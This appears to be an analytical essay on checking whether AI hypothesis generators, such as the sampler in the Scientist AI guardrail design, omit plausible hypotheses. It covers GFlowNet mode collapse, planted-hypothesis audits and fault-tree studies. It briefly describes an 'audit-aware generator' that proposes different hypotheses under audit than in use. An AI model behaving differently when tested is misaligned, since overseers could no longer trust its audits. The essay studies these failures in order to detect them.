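# Auditing whether a theory generator covers the hypotheses it should

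## What a theory generator is and what it means to omit a hypothesis

A theory generator is a system, usually a trained neural network, that takes data and proposes explanations for them. It proposes at random, so two runs on the same data can produce different explanations. Another component then scores the proposals and uses them to make predictions. Auditing a generator for coverage means checking whether it proposes the explanations that the data support. A bad proposal does little damage because the scorer can give it a low score, but the scorer can't score an explanation that was never proposed. Such an omission can bias every later prediction even if nothing the system states is false.

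Such explanations are called hypotheses or theories, and the two words are used interchangeably here. A generator writes them in a theory language, a stated set of allowed expressions. One common language consists of causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. People build generators because lists like these are too long to go through in full.

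### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before we see the data, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives an unnormalized score, which we can compute for one hypothesis without knowing the others. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, the hypothesis's probability after we see the data.

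Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets eight heads. The two hypotheses are that the coin is fair, with a prior of 0.95, and that it is a trick coin that lands heads 80% of the time, with a prior of 0.05. The observed sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, if the coin is fair, and 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, if it is the trick coin. Multiplying by the priors gives unnormalized scores of about 0.00093 and 0.00034, so the posteriors are 73% for the fair coin and 27% for the trick coin. If the trick coin is left off the list of hypotheses, the posterior of the fair coin becomes 100%, although the coin, the data and the arithmetic are the same.

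Summing the scores is easy for two hypotheses but infeasible for 10¹⁸. One solution is an amortized sampler, a network that does most of its computation once, during training, and then generates hypotheses for new data directly, whereas an ordinary search would start again each time. The sampler should generate hypotheses with frequencies that match the posterior.

### The Scientist AI

Omitted hypotheses would matter for any theory generator, but the safety of one proposal depends heavily on avoiding them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates causal theories to explain observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action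 proposed by another AI would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

In this design, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less probable, and it has to assign the data 1,024 times as much probability for the two to become equally probable. To make a prediction, the ideal system averages the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

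The safety comes from averaging over explanations. Bengio and colleagues consider two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training can settle on either, and if it settles on the one that doesn't predict harm, there is no warning. Averaging over both halves the predicted probability of harm, which is still high enough for a guardrail. But this only works if the average includes the explanation that predicts harm.

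Since the full average is intractable, Bengio and colleagues propose approximating it with neural networks and suggest GFlowNets as a candidate. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its score. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training objective "pushes the learned hypothesis generator to cover all the plausible hypotheses", but note that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains. An omission can also spread from the world model to the inference machine, which can train on synthetic data simulated from the world model's theories. If the world model never proposes some theory, the simulations contain no examples of what the world would look like if that theory were true, so the synthetic data can't train the inference machine on such cases.

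The July 2026 version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the work differently, between an Explainer and a Predictor. The Explainer is an amortized sampler that proposes latent statements, whose truth the data do not record directly. The Predictor assigns their probabilities. To answer a question using the Explainer, the system draws a small set of latent statements, has the Predictor evaluate whether each is true, and works out the answer on that basis. It repeats this with other sets and averages the results. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation, "not an independent source of truth".

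In theory, this makes an omission less harmful than in the 2025 design. By the law of total probability, an exact Predictor would give the same answer whichever latent statements it averaged over, because its probability of harm given the listed statements would already include the contribution of the unlisted ones. But an exact Predictor would not need an Explainer. The Explainer is there to improve on the network's direct answers, which Bengio and colleagues call "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution". So the list matters most in unfamiliar cases, where the direct answer is weakest.

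One rule in the 2026 design forces some coverage. When a query involves somebody's assertion of a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. If a query mentions a manufacturer's statement that a valve is safe, the latent statements must include "the valve is safe". This rule protects hypotheses that somebody has already stated, but not a fault that nobody has described. The paper's main safety theorem doesn't fill this gap. It bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute, and a hypothesis missed because the sampling budget ran out seems to be such a mistake.

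### Four kinds of omission

In the simplest case, the generator gives a hypothesis probability zero, so no number of draws will produce it. A network that generates expressions symbol by symbol seldom assigns an exact zero itself. The zeros tend to come from limits on how the network is sampled, such as a cap on length or a rule that discards the least likely continuations at every step.

More often, the generator probably has some chance of proposing the hypothesis, but too small a chance to be useful. If it proposes a hypothesis with probability *q* on each independent draw, the probability that *N* draws all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*N*. For a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.05, a faithful generator has *q* = 0.05 and misses it in about 0.6% of runs of 100 draws. A generator with *q* = 0.0005, a hundred times too low, misses it in 95% of those runs and in 61% of runs of 1,000 draws. A claim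 about coverage therefore means little without the number of draws.

A hypothesis may also lie outside the theory language. Suppose the language consists of causal graphs on five measured variables, but a sixth, unmeasured variable affects two of them, which no graph in the language can represent. The posterior may well concentrate on graphs with a direct arrow between those two variables, and the generator may reproduce this posterior perfectly. Omitted mass, the total posterior probability of all omitted hypotheses, does not reflect this failure, because a hypothesis the language cannot express has no posterior probability within it.

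Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the language put no limit on the length of theories, and they left open how to choose the language. The 2026 design formally requires the language to contain at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues support this requirement by citing the generality of natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Their argument seems fair as to what can be expressed, but the length-based prior can still nearly rule out a theory that the language includes. If each bit halves the prior, a theory that needs 30 bits more than its rivals starts about a billion times less probable, and an awkward vocabulary can easily add 30 bits.

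Finally, omissions may be selective, meaning that they follow a pattern, whether the missing hypotheses have zero probability, have too little probability or cannot be expressed in the language. Imagine 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, of which 50 give harm a probability of 0.90 and the rest 0.01. The correct estimate of harm is 5.45%. If a generator drops 50 hypotheses at random, it omits 5% of the probability mass, and its estimate will usually stay within about 0.3 percentage points of the correct one. If it instead drops the 50 that give harm a probability of 0.90, it omits the same mass but its estimate falls to 1%.

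Selective omission can happen without intent. A generator might omit alarming hypotheses because they are longer than the others or rarer in the training data. Omission can also differ between test cases and real ones, so that a generator proposes a hypothesis during an audit but omits it in use. A generator whose proposals differ in this way, for whatever reason, is called an audit-aware generator.

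### Why an honest scorer does not repair the list

Suppose the scorer is honest, meaning that it correctly computes prior times likelihood for each hypothesis it receives. In the coin example, the fair coin scored 0.00093. Its posterior is that score divided by the sum of all the scores, so it is 100% if the sum is 0.00093 and 73% if the sum is 0.00126. The fair coin's score doesn't determine which sum is correct, because the sum has to include hypotheses that the scorer never received. Greater precision would not help, and a second honest scorer working from the same list would agree with the first, which might look like confirmation.

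Importance weighting can correct for hypotheses that a generator proposes too rarely. It weights each draw in proportion to its score divided by the probability of proposing it, so a high-scoring hypothesis that is rarely proposed gets a large weight when it is drawn. With enough draws this converges on the right answer, but it can only reweight hypotheses that have been drawn. If the generator proposes a hypothesis with probability *q* = 0.0005, about 95% of 100-draw runs will not include it, and if *q* = 0, it will never be drawn.

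Another patch is to reserve some probability for "something else". But "something else" makes no definite prediction about the data, so nobody can compute its likelihood, and somebody has to guess how much probability to reserve.

Omitting a hypothesis can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose four hypotheses, A to D, account for everything in the language, and we want to know whether an action would cause serious harm.

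| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm if true | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| All four | 1.00 | | 0.058 |

The correct estimate is 5.8%. If the generator omits D, the scorer renormalizes the other three, dividing their posteriors by 0.95 so that they again add up to 1. A, B and C now have posteriors of about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, in the right proportions to one another, and the estimate is 0.013 / 0.95, or about 1.4%. A guardrail with a threshold of 3% would have blocked the action and now lets it through. (In the 2026 design the same sum describes a Predictor whose answers given A, B and C allow nothing for D.)

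How much an omission matters depends on what the missing hypothesis predicts as well as on its probability. The generator in this example omits only 5% of the mass, so it does well by that measure. Omitting C instead would lose twice as much mass but move the estimate only to 6.2%, which hardly matters. Omitting A would lose 60% of the mass and raise the estimate to 13%, an error on the side of caution. The three remaining hypotheses carry no information about what the missing one predicts.

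### Readers of a list do not notice the cuts

A person looking over the list may also miss what a scorer cannot catch. Experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, have tested this. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree for a car that fails to start and varied what it contained. The same three psychologists later described the design and the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

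The participants were college students in three groups. The first group, of 93, got a full tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The second, of 29, got a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The third, of 26, got a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 delays from starting failure belonged to each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If the students with a pruned tree had allowed for the missing branches, their share for "other" would have exceeded the full-tree group's by the total that group gave to those branches.

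The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of them judged the full tree, and 16 judged the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, gives the share that "other" would get if people simply scaled up the branches they were shown.

| Readers and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | Share due to "other" | Share from scaling up alone |
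|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The students in the top row behaved almost exactly like a scorer that renormalizes. Their figure for the battery went from 26.4% with the full tree to 43.2% with the pruned one, the same increase that scaling up alone gives. A second study replicated the result and also found that people with a pruned tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than people with the full tree did, the same direction of error as in the example with hypothesis D.

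The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students given the same pruned tree. They may therefore have been somewhat more sensitive to the cuts than the students, although Slovic and colleagues conclude that they were nearly as insensitive as lay people. There were too few mechanics to estimate the gap precisely, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the domain showed less bias, though they still adjusted incompletely.

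There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The share "due" comes from the full-tree group's judgments, so the experiments show that the groups' judgments were inconsistent, but not which group was right about cars. The students might also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had left out only unimportant causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested credibility as one of three possible explanations by varying how credible the cover story was. They single out another explanation, biased availability (the tendency to give too little weight to causes that do not come to mind), as a broad threat to such estimates. They add that ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to can make the problem worse.

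Review by domain experts is therefore useful, but it is a weak check on omissions from a generator's list. The mechanics knew the subject and still left more than half of the missing share out of "other".

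## The case that correct training removes omissions

Reviewers can't reliably notice what is missing from a list, but a generator might not need reviewers if its training penalizes every omission. Bengio and colleagues describe such training in their 2026 design. They wanted to show that the Predictor would be accurate and honest, but their argument is also the best reason to think a well-trained generator leaves out nothing important.

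### An objective that only the posterior minimizes

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero when the system's answers equal the posterior probabilities on every query in a fixed family, and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, omitting hypothesis D lowered the estimated risk from 5.8% to 1.4%. Since 1.4% is not the posterior probability, the loss is positive and training can still reduce it. The requirement applies to final answers, including those averaged over the Explainer's statements, so an omission by the Explainer adds to the loss whenever it changes an answer.

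On this view, an auditor who finds an omission learns only that training stopped too early. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so the training target is fixed, and the system should approach it as compute grows.

The design also removes one cause of selective omission. If developers trained a guardrail partly on how satisfied its operators were, training would favor networks that leave out alarming hypotheses, because operators dislike having their actions blocked. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the loss, the updates, and the choice of which saved version to deploy be independent of the consequences of deploying the answers. Omissions could still coincide with harm by chance, but training would not encourage them.

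The rule that the Explainer must include the truth of any asserted claim (Requirement 4.6) also serves a purpose in training. Most text records only that somebody said something, so a network trained to predict it could learn what people say about valves without estimating whether a valve is safe. If "the valve is safe" is among the latent statements, the network must assign it a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well the statement helps explain the records. A single faulty valve can explain a complaint, an inspection report and a manufacturer's denial, so Bengio and colleagues expect statements of fact to be central to the best explanations.

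### What the argument assumes

Training should end up at the unique minimum, and Bengio and colleagues assume that it does (Assumption 4.13). Specifically, they assume that the share of deployment queries on which the answer differs noticeably from the posterior shrinks to zero as training continues. From this they prove that overconfident answers become rare. At a tolerance of 5%, an answer is overconfident if it is below 2.5% when the posterior is above 5%, and omitting hypothesis D produces one. The proof is short and seems correct, but for omissions it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a generator that kept omitting hypotheses like D on a fixed share of queries would violate the assumption.

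The result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how much training is enough. It concerns the share of queries, so it allows large errors on rare ones. Bengio and colleagues compare these errors to the failure of a well-established scientific theory when new experiments probe untested conditions. A guardrail may be needed most in those conditions.

The safety theorem does not rely on convergence. It bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized Predictors with similar losses, and the factor by which training can increase that share. To illustrate why the share should be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To be dangerous, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake,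 and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They add that the theorem does not assume independence, and omissions are a good reason not to assume it. If the generator never proposes that flattery can deepen a delusion, the guardrail may misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason. The theorem excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which probably covers most omissions. An omission that lowers thousands of estimates together is harder to classify, because it is honest but its effects look coordinated. Multiplying small probabilities, as if the errors were independent, would badly underestimate how often this happens.

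All of these results measure the system against the posterior, not the truth. If the data contain little evidence of a hazard, the posterior may give it almost no probability, and a generator that rarely proposes it is then behaving correctly. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior gives appreciable probability to the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems do not settle.

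Bengio and colleagues also say that developers should test the supporting assumptions where possible in any real implementation, and they suggest inspecting samples from the Explainer as one check (Remark 4.12). This check is for the assumption that statements of fact play a central part in explanations. Inspection suits that assumption because the inspector is looking for something that ought to be present. It works much less well for finding omissions, as the students and mechanics with pruned fault trees showed. Since Bengio and colleagues regard the Explainer as a device for computational efficiency, they may not have meant the check to detect omissions.

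### Trajectory balance

The 2026 requirements specify what the loss must achieve but not its formula. GFlowNets, which the 2025 Scientist AI proposal suggested as a candidate, have explicit loss formulas, which make it easier to see what could go wrong. One widely used formula is trajectory balance.

A GFlowNet can build a causal graph by starting with no arrows and adding one at a time. Each order of additions is a path, and several paths can lead to the same graph. Trajectory balance requires that for every path

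*Z* × *F* = *S* × *B*

Here *F* is the probability that the generator follows the path, and *S* is the unnormalized score of the finished hypothesis. *B* is the probability that a backward policy, which takes the finished hypothesis apart at random, follows the same path in reverse. *Z* is a single number that the network learns.

The values of *B* over all paths to a given hypothesis sum to 1. Summing the equation over those paths therefore shows that *Z* times the probability of generating the hypothesis equals its score. Summing over all hypotheses then shows that *Z* equals the sum of all the scores. So the generator produces each hypothesis with a probability equal to its score divided by that sum, which is its posterior. The loss for a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the equation's two sides, and it is zero only if they are equal.

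If the equation holds on every path, no hypothesis with a positive score can be missing. But training computes the loss only on the paths it samples, and in basic "on-policy" training the generator supplies those paths. Suppose hypotheses A to D have scores of 60, 25, 10 and 5, with one path each, so that *B* is always 1. The generator never produces D, and it produces A, B and C with probabilities 60/95, 25/95 and 10/95. If *Z* is 95, multiplying these probabilities by *Z* gives the correct scores of 60, 25 and 10. The loss is then zero on every path the generator follows, although D is missing and *Z* should be 100.

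*Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A generator with zero average loss on its own samples correctly scores the hypotheses it can produce and implicitly gives all others a score of zero. Like the honest scorer, it has renormalized over an incomplete list.

If the generator produces D very rarely instead of never, its occasional appearance might reveal the problem. The table below shows the calculation for a generator that already satisfies the equation for A, B and C.

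| How often the generator produces D | Loss on D's path | Contribution to the average loss | Chance that 1,000 draws miss D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 0 | 0 | about 0% |
| 0.5% | 5.5 | 0.028 | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 22 | 0.011 | 61% |
| 0.005% | 48 | 0.0024 | 95% |
| Never | none computed | 0 | 100% |

From the second row down, the average loss falls as the omission gets worse. The error on D's path grows, but the path turns up so much less often that the larger error adds little to the average. Dall'Antonia and colleagues describe the same effect during training. Once the generator has fitted the easy-to-reach hypotheses, the remaining loss is the loss on the hard ones multiplied by the probability of visiting them, which leaves very little to learn from.

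*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that the loss can look converged while the equation is badly violated on undiscovered modes. Larger batches help little, because the extra paths come from the same generator and mostly lead to modes it has already found. Bengio also co-authored this paper, so the objection comes from within the research program it affects.

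The argument from the unique minimum still holds. A generator that omits D has not minimized the loss over all paths, and if D has any chance of appearing, training will sample it eventually. The practical questions are how long that takes and where the paths come from. GFlowNets can also learn "off-policy", from paths supplied by another source. The 2026 design draws its training queries from a separate distribution, which must give safety-relevant queries as a group some minimum weight. That helps, but a single query can still get very little weight. If a million safety queries share 1% of the weight equally, each draw has a one in 100 million chance of selecting a given one.

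The objection applies more directly to the Explainer, which chooses the latent statements itself. Requirement 4.6 only partly answers it, because claims that nobody has made still depend on the Explainer's sampling.

### A chain with a reward at each end

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) illustrates how long "eventually" can be with an example that has no branching. The generator starts at one end of a chain of states, and at each state it either exits or moves to the next. The first and last states have high scores, and those between have low ones.

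An untrained generator exits with probability 1/2 at every state, so it reaches a state *N* steps away with probability 2⁻*ᴺ*, which is about one in a thousand for 10 steps and one in a million for 20. In the experiment, the chain had 100 states, with scores of 101 at each end and 1 everywhere else. The last state is 99 steps away, so the untrained generator reaches it with probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, although the correct probability of ending there is 101/300, or about 34%.

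Training can make long walks either less or more likely. They become rarer at first because the generator soon learns that exiting immediately earns a high score. But it found the last state after about 190,000 paths, far fewer than 10³⁰, presumably because the states in the middle have equal scores, and sampling them equally often requires longer walks than the untrained generator takes. After 200,000 paths it had still not converged. Malek and colleagues also found that two standard ways of adding randomness, tempering and occasional random moves, did not solve the problem.

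The chain resembles a theory whose parts explain little until they are all in place, such as the theory that five separate faults together caused an accident. Partial versions score poorly, so a generator that builds theories step by step gets little signal to continue. Many theories are easier to reach than this, and a network that has learned general patterns may not have to find each one separately. Still, the example shows that a hypothesis with a large posterior probability can be hard to find.

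### Sending a second generator where the loss is high

Malek and colleagues respond by training an auxiliary GFlowNet alongside the main one. Its target is the original score plus a multiple of the main generator's loss, so it favors paths that the main generator has learned poorly. The main generator then trains on a mixture of its own paths and the auxiliary's. The auxiliary can't measure the loss on a path it has never sampled either, but it tends to move away from regions that the main generator has already learned.

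Loss-guided training greatly reduced the error on grids with high scores near the corners, where the correct distribution is known. On a two-dimensional grid of 128 × 128 cells, the error was about 91% lower than with on-policy training. In another task, generating balanced sequences of brackets, the number of distinct valid sequences in 16,000 samples rose from 54 to 7,553 at length 48. At length 24, however, ordinary training found 15,309 and loss-guided training only 7,770, so the method can reduce diversity where ordinary training already works.

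The results for causal graphs matter most for theory generators, and they are weak. With 10 variables, sampled graphs differed from the true graph by an average of 37.3 edits with ordinary training and 36.7 with the auxiliary, a difference well within the error bars. The error bars also overlap in most of the other comparisons, which range from 5 to 13 variables. These measures also compare samples only with the graph that generated the data, so they provide little evidence about whether the generator covers the other graphs that the data support. Testing that would require a comparison with the exact posterior.

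### Training on what earlier generators missed

Dall'Antonia and colleagues train generators one after another. Once the first is trained, they freeze it and compute the score it implies for each hypothesis. In the example with D, the implied scores are 60, 25, 10 and 0. Subtracting them from the true scores leaves 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the second generator trains on this remainder. If it succeeds, it learns a *Z* of 5. Sampling from the first generator 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time then restores the correct posterior.

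This helps because A, B and C no longer attract the second generator, but that generator still has to reach D. The proof of correct sampling for the combined generators assumes that training covers every path. A companion result shows that once the earlier generators have the scores right, an ideal new generator learns a *Z* of zero and so does no damage.

The researchers tested this on three patterns of scores on a 31 × 31 grid, training single and combined generators for the same total of 10,000 epochs. With on-policy training, two generators reduced the error by about 85% on a pattern of rings and 81% on a pattern of two crescents. On a pattern of eight separate peaks, two generators reduced it by only 11%, and three by 28%. The method therefore helped least at finding several isolated peaks, which is fairly close to the case that worries an auditor.

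They also generated short peptides (chains of up to ten amino acids) and counted the distinct ones that a separate model predicted would kill microbes. In the off-policy condition with the most noise, a single generator found 4,958 on average and a pair trained on the remainder found 59,787. But a variant that trains the new generator so that the combined scores match the target found only 163. The size of the effect is less believable than its direction, because the spread between runs was often larger than the average and some reported averages exceed the roughly 60,000 peptides that the described sampling schedule would draw.

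### Dividing the hypotheses among many generators

Younis and colleagues train their generators in parallel. A classifier divides each hypothesis's score among the generators, in shares that add up to the full score, and each generator trains on its own share. The classifier also learns which hypotheses each generator tends to produce, so early differences between the generators grow into specialization. If every generator matches its target, sampling from them in proportion to their learned values of *Z* gives the correct posterior. In the exchange version, a generator that produces a path belonging to another generator sends the path to that generator for training.

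A test with four generators checked whether they combine properly. Each generator alone covered a sparse subset of 1,024 modes, but the mixture spread its samples almost evenly over all of them, as it should have.

The main comparison gave every method the same total of 262 million paths. One task, from plant breeding, was to find combinations of genetic variants that meet a target. With 64 generators, the exchange version found 39% of the 1,024 best combinations. Independent generators found 31%, and 64 copies of one generator that averaged their updates found 20%. Without the exchange, dividing the scores did no better than independent training.

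These gains are real, but 61% of the optima are still missing. The task has 20 genetic positions with two settings each, or 1,048,576 combinations, and listing them all would have taken about 1/250 of the budget. The missing optima need not amount to 61% of the probability, however. The scores penalize some of the best combinations more than others, so even a perfect sampler would produce some of them rarely.

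The gains also depend on the problem and the loss. When the modes were tiny and far apart, adding generators helped none of the methods because, as Younis and colleagues explain, it was hard to reach any mode at all. With a loss that, unlike trajectory balance, also scores parts of paths, ordinary training held up much better as generators were added. On one of the hardest grids, all four methods tested with this loss finished within 7% of one another.

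In most of these experiments, the researchers could detect missing modes because they already knew what should be there. Malek and colleagues had a formula for the number of valid bracket sequences, Dall'Antonia and colleagues could compute the correct probability of each of the 961 grid cells, and Younis and colleagues had designed tasks with a known number of optima. Nobody had a complete list for the peptides, so the counts could show only that one generator had found more than another.

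## The case for planting known hypotheses and counting how many come back

Most theory languages are too large for an auditor to list every hypothesis the generator should propose, but the auditor can build test cases where one right answer is known. To do this, the auditor picks a hypothesis, simulates data from it and checks whether the generator proposes it from those data. The chosen hypothesis is called a planted hypothesis, and the generator's recovery rate is the share of planted hypotheses it proposes within a stated number of draws.

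### The protocol

Suppose the theory language consists of causal graphs on ten variables. Each test has five steps:

1. Choose a graph and set the strength of each arrow.
2. Simulate data from it, say 500 rows of ten measurements.
3. Give the generator the data and nothing else.
4. Draw *K* proposals.
5. Check whether any proposal is equivalent to the planted graph.

The auditor repeats this with other graphs and reports the share recovered, together with *K*.

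The auditor handles one hypothesis at a time, so the test doesn't require a list of all hypotheses. It works for formulas, computer programs or English sentences, as long as someone can simulate data from them. The auditor also chooses which hypotheses to plant, and can focus on those a generator seems likely to omit, such as long or alarming ones.

### Deciding whether two hypotheses match

Step 5 is hard because the generator may recover a plant in a different form. If the plant is *x*(*x* + 1) and the generator proposes *x*² + *x*, it has recovered the plant. A computer can settle simple cases like this by rewriting both formulas in a standard form, but that doesn't always work in richer languages. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on checking software, points out that no algorithm can always tell whether two variants of a program behave identically. Any practical check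 will therefore either reject some true matches or accept some false ones. Formulas with fitted numbers also need a tolerance, which determines whether 2.03*x* counts as a recovery of 2*x*.

Recovery is harder to score for causal graphs because different graphs can predict the same data. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are related, but that the relation disappears once we know B. Unless the data include experiments, or the language restricts the form of the relationships, we can't tell these graphs apart however much data we have. If the auditor plants the first and the generator proposes the second, the mismatch is not an error by the generator.

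An auditor can remedy this by treating all three graphs as one hypothesis, but should also check how often each one appears, because merging them can hide an omission. The graphs differ in what they predict when somebody intervenes. Forcing B to change would affect C in the first and third graphs but not in the second. A generator that only ever proposed the second graph would pass the merged test, and a guardrail that relied on that generator would miss any harm that B causes through C. A faithful generator proposes all three in proportion to their priors.

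Another way to match hypotheses is to compare their predictions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) plants differences between groups of synthetic texts. A language model marks whether each generated hypothesis is true of each test text, and the researchers compare these marks with the correct ones, which they know from how they built the texts. This method handles differences in wording well, but it can't distinguish two hypotheses that agree on the test texts, as "mentions a hospital" and "mentions a nurse" might.

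### When a miss counts against the generator

The plant produced the data, but it need not be the most probable explanation of them. If the data are few or noisy, a simpler rival may have a higher posterior. Let *p* be the plant's posterior probability. By the earlier formula for repeated draws, a faithful generator recovers the plant within *K* draws with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a faithful generator has a probability of *p* = 0.05 of producing a planted hypothesis on each independent draw, it has a 64% chance of producing it at least once in 20 draws and a 99.4% chance in 100. It would therefore miss the plant in more than a third of 20-draw tests.

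Missing one plant in 20 draws is weak evidence of a gap, but the auditor can combine many tests. If the formula gives plant *i* a recovery probability of *rᵢ*, a faithful generator should recover about Σ*rᵢ* plants, with a variance of Σ*rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*). With 200 plants, each with *p* = 0.05, and 20 draws per plant, the expected total is 128 and the standard deviation is 6.8. A total of 110 would be 2.7 standard deviations below that, and chance alone would produce a total that low less than 1% of the time.

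The choice of *K* affects which faults show up. The table gives the expected number of recoveries out of the same 200 plants.

| Generator | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 199 |
| Proposes each plant with probability 0.039 instead of 0.05 | 110 | 196 |
| Faithful for 180 plants, never proposes the other 20 | 115 | 179 |

The two faulty generators look much alike with 20 draws. With 100 draws, the faithful generator's standard deviation is only 1.1, so the generator that never proposes 20 of the plants stands out.

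*p* is usually unknown because it depends on the sum of all the scores. An auditor can get around this by simulating so much data that the plant, or its group of indistinguishable graphs, has a posterior close to 1. Almost any miss is then a fault. But this tests only clear cases, and a generator could recover every near-certain plant while dropping every hypothesis like D in the guardrail example, which had a posterior of 5%.

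The other way is to draw the plants at random from the prior. Given the simulated data, the plant then has the same distribution as one more draw from the posterior. So if the generator is faithful, the plant should appear among its *K* proposals as often as an extra proposal from the same generator would, and the auditor can measure both rates without knowing *p*.

Suppose hypotheses A to D have posteriors of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% in each of many simulated data sets, and a generator omits D. A 21st proposal would repeat one of the first 20 98.8% of the time, but the planted hypothesis would be among those 20 only 93.9% of the time. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.95, which correctly implies that 5% of the posterior is missing. This works less well when the posterior is spread over so many hypotheses that proposals rarely repeat, because both rates are then close to zero.

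### Error seeding in software

Software engineers had a similar idea half a century ago. In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program and having a tester look for errors without being told which were planted. Suppose the engineers seed *S* errors, and the tester finds *s* of them along with *n* natural ones. If the tester finds the same share of both kinds, the program originally contained about

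*S* × *n* / *s*

natural errors, of which *n* × (*S* − *s*) / *s* remain.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, traces the method to wildlife censuses and works through an example. A program contains 80 natural errors, and the engineers seed 20 more. The tester finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded and 19 natural. The estimate is 20 × 19 / 6, or about 63 natural errors, so 44 seem to remain when the true number is 61. Small counts make the estimate very unstable. If five of the 25 errors had been seeded, it would have been exactly 80, and if four had been, 105.

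More testing can reduce that instability, but it can't correct the mistake of assuming that seeded and natural errors are equally easy to find. The 1977 report concedes that some errors seem to turn up quickly while others are consistently hard to find, and it starts from what it calls "the rash assumption that basically the process works". *Fault-Based Testing* compares the mistake to estimating the number of trout in a lake by tagging chub, a different fish that may be easier to catch.

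The same calculation applies to theory generators. Suppose a generator recovers 80% of the planted hypotheses and proposes 40 well-supported hypotheses for a real data set. If it finds natural hypotheses at the same 80% rate, there are about 50 and it has missed 10. If it finds them at half that rate, there are about 100 and it has missed 60. Whether planted hypotheses resemble natural ones closely enough is a separate dispute, but the 1977 report suggests a partial remedy, which is to sort errors by difficulty and estimate each category separately. An auditor could likewise report separate recovery rates for short and long hypotheses.

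### HypoBench

Researchers now use planted hypotheses to test language models that generate theories. An earlier benchmark, *DiscoveryBench* (2024), tested whether a system could reach a single target hypothesis in each task. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data sets that can contain several planted rules. One task is to work out from students' records why a college admits some applicants and rejects others. *HypoBench* makes its tasks harder by adding more relevant features, interactions between features, random noise in the outcomes, and irrelevant features.

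To compute the "hypothesis discovery rate", a language model first checks whether a generated hypothesis shares any input variable with the planted one, then scores how well it captures the relationship, from 0 to 1. If the planted rule admits students with an A in math and at least two publications, a hypothesis that mentions only the A scores 0.5. Because the rate includes partial credit, a rate that counted only full recoveries would presumably be lower.

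With HypoGeniC, the best of the hypothesis-generation methods tested, the rates on the easiest tasks ranged from 75.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 93.8% for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. When rules combined three or four features, the best model reached only 38.8%. Noise cut the Llama model's rate to 40.0%, and distractors cut it to 38.3%.

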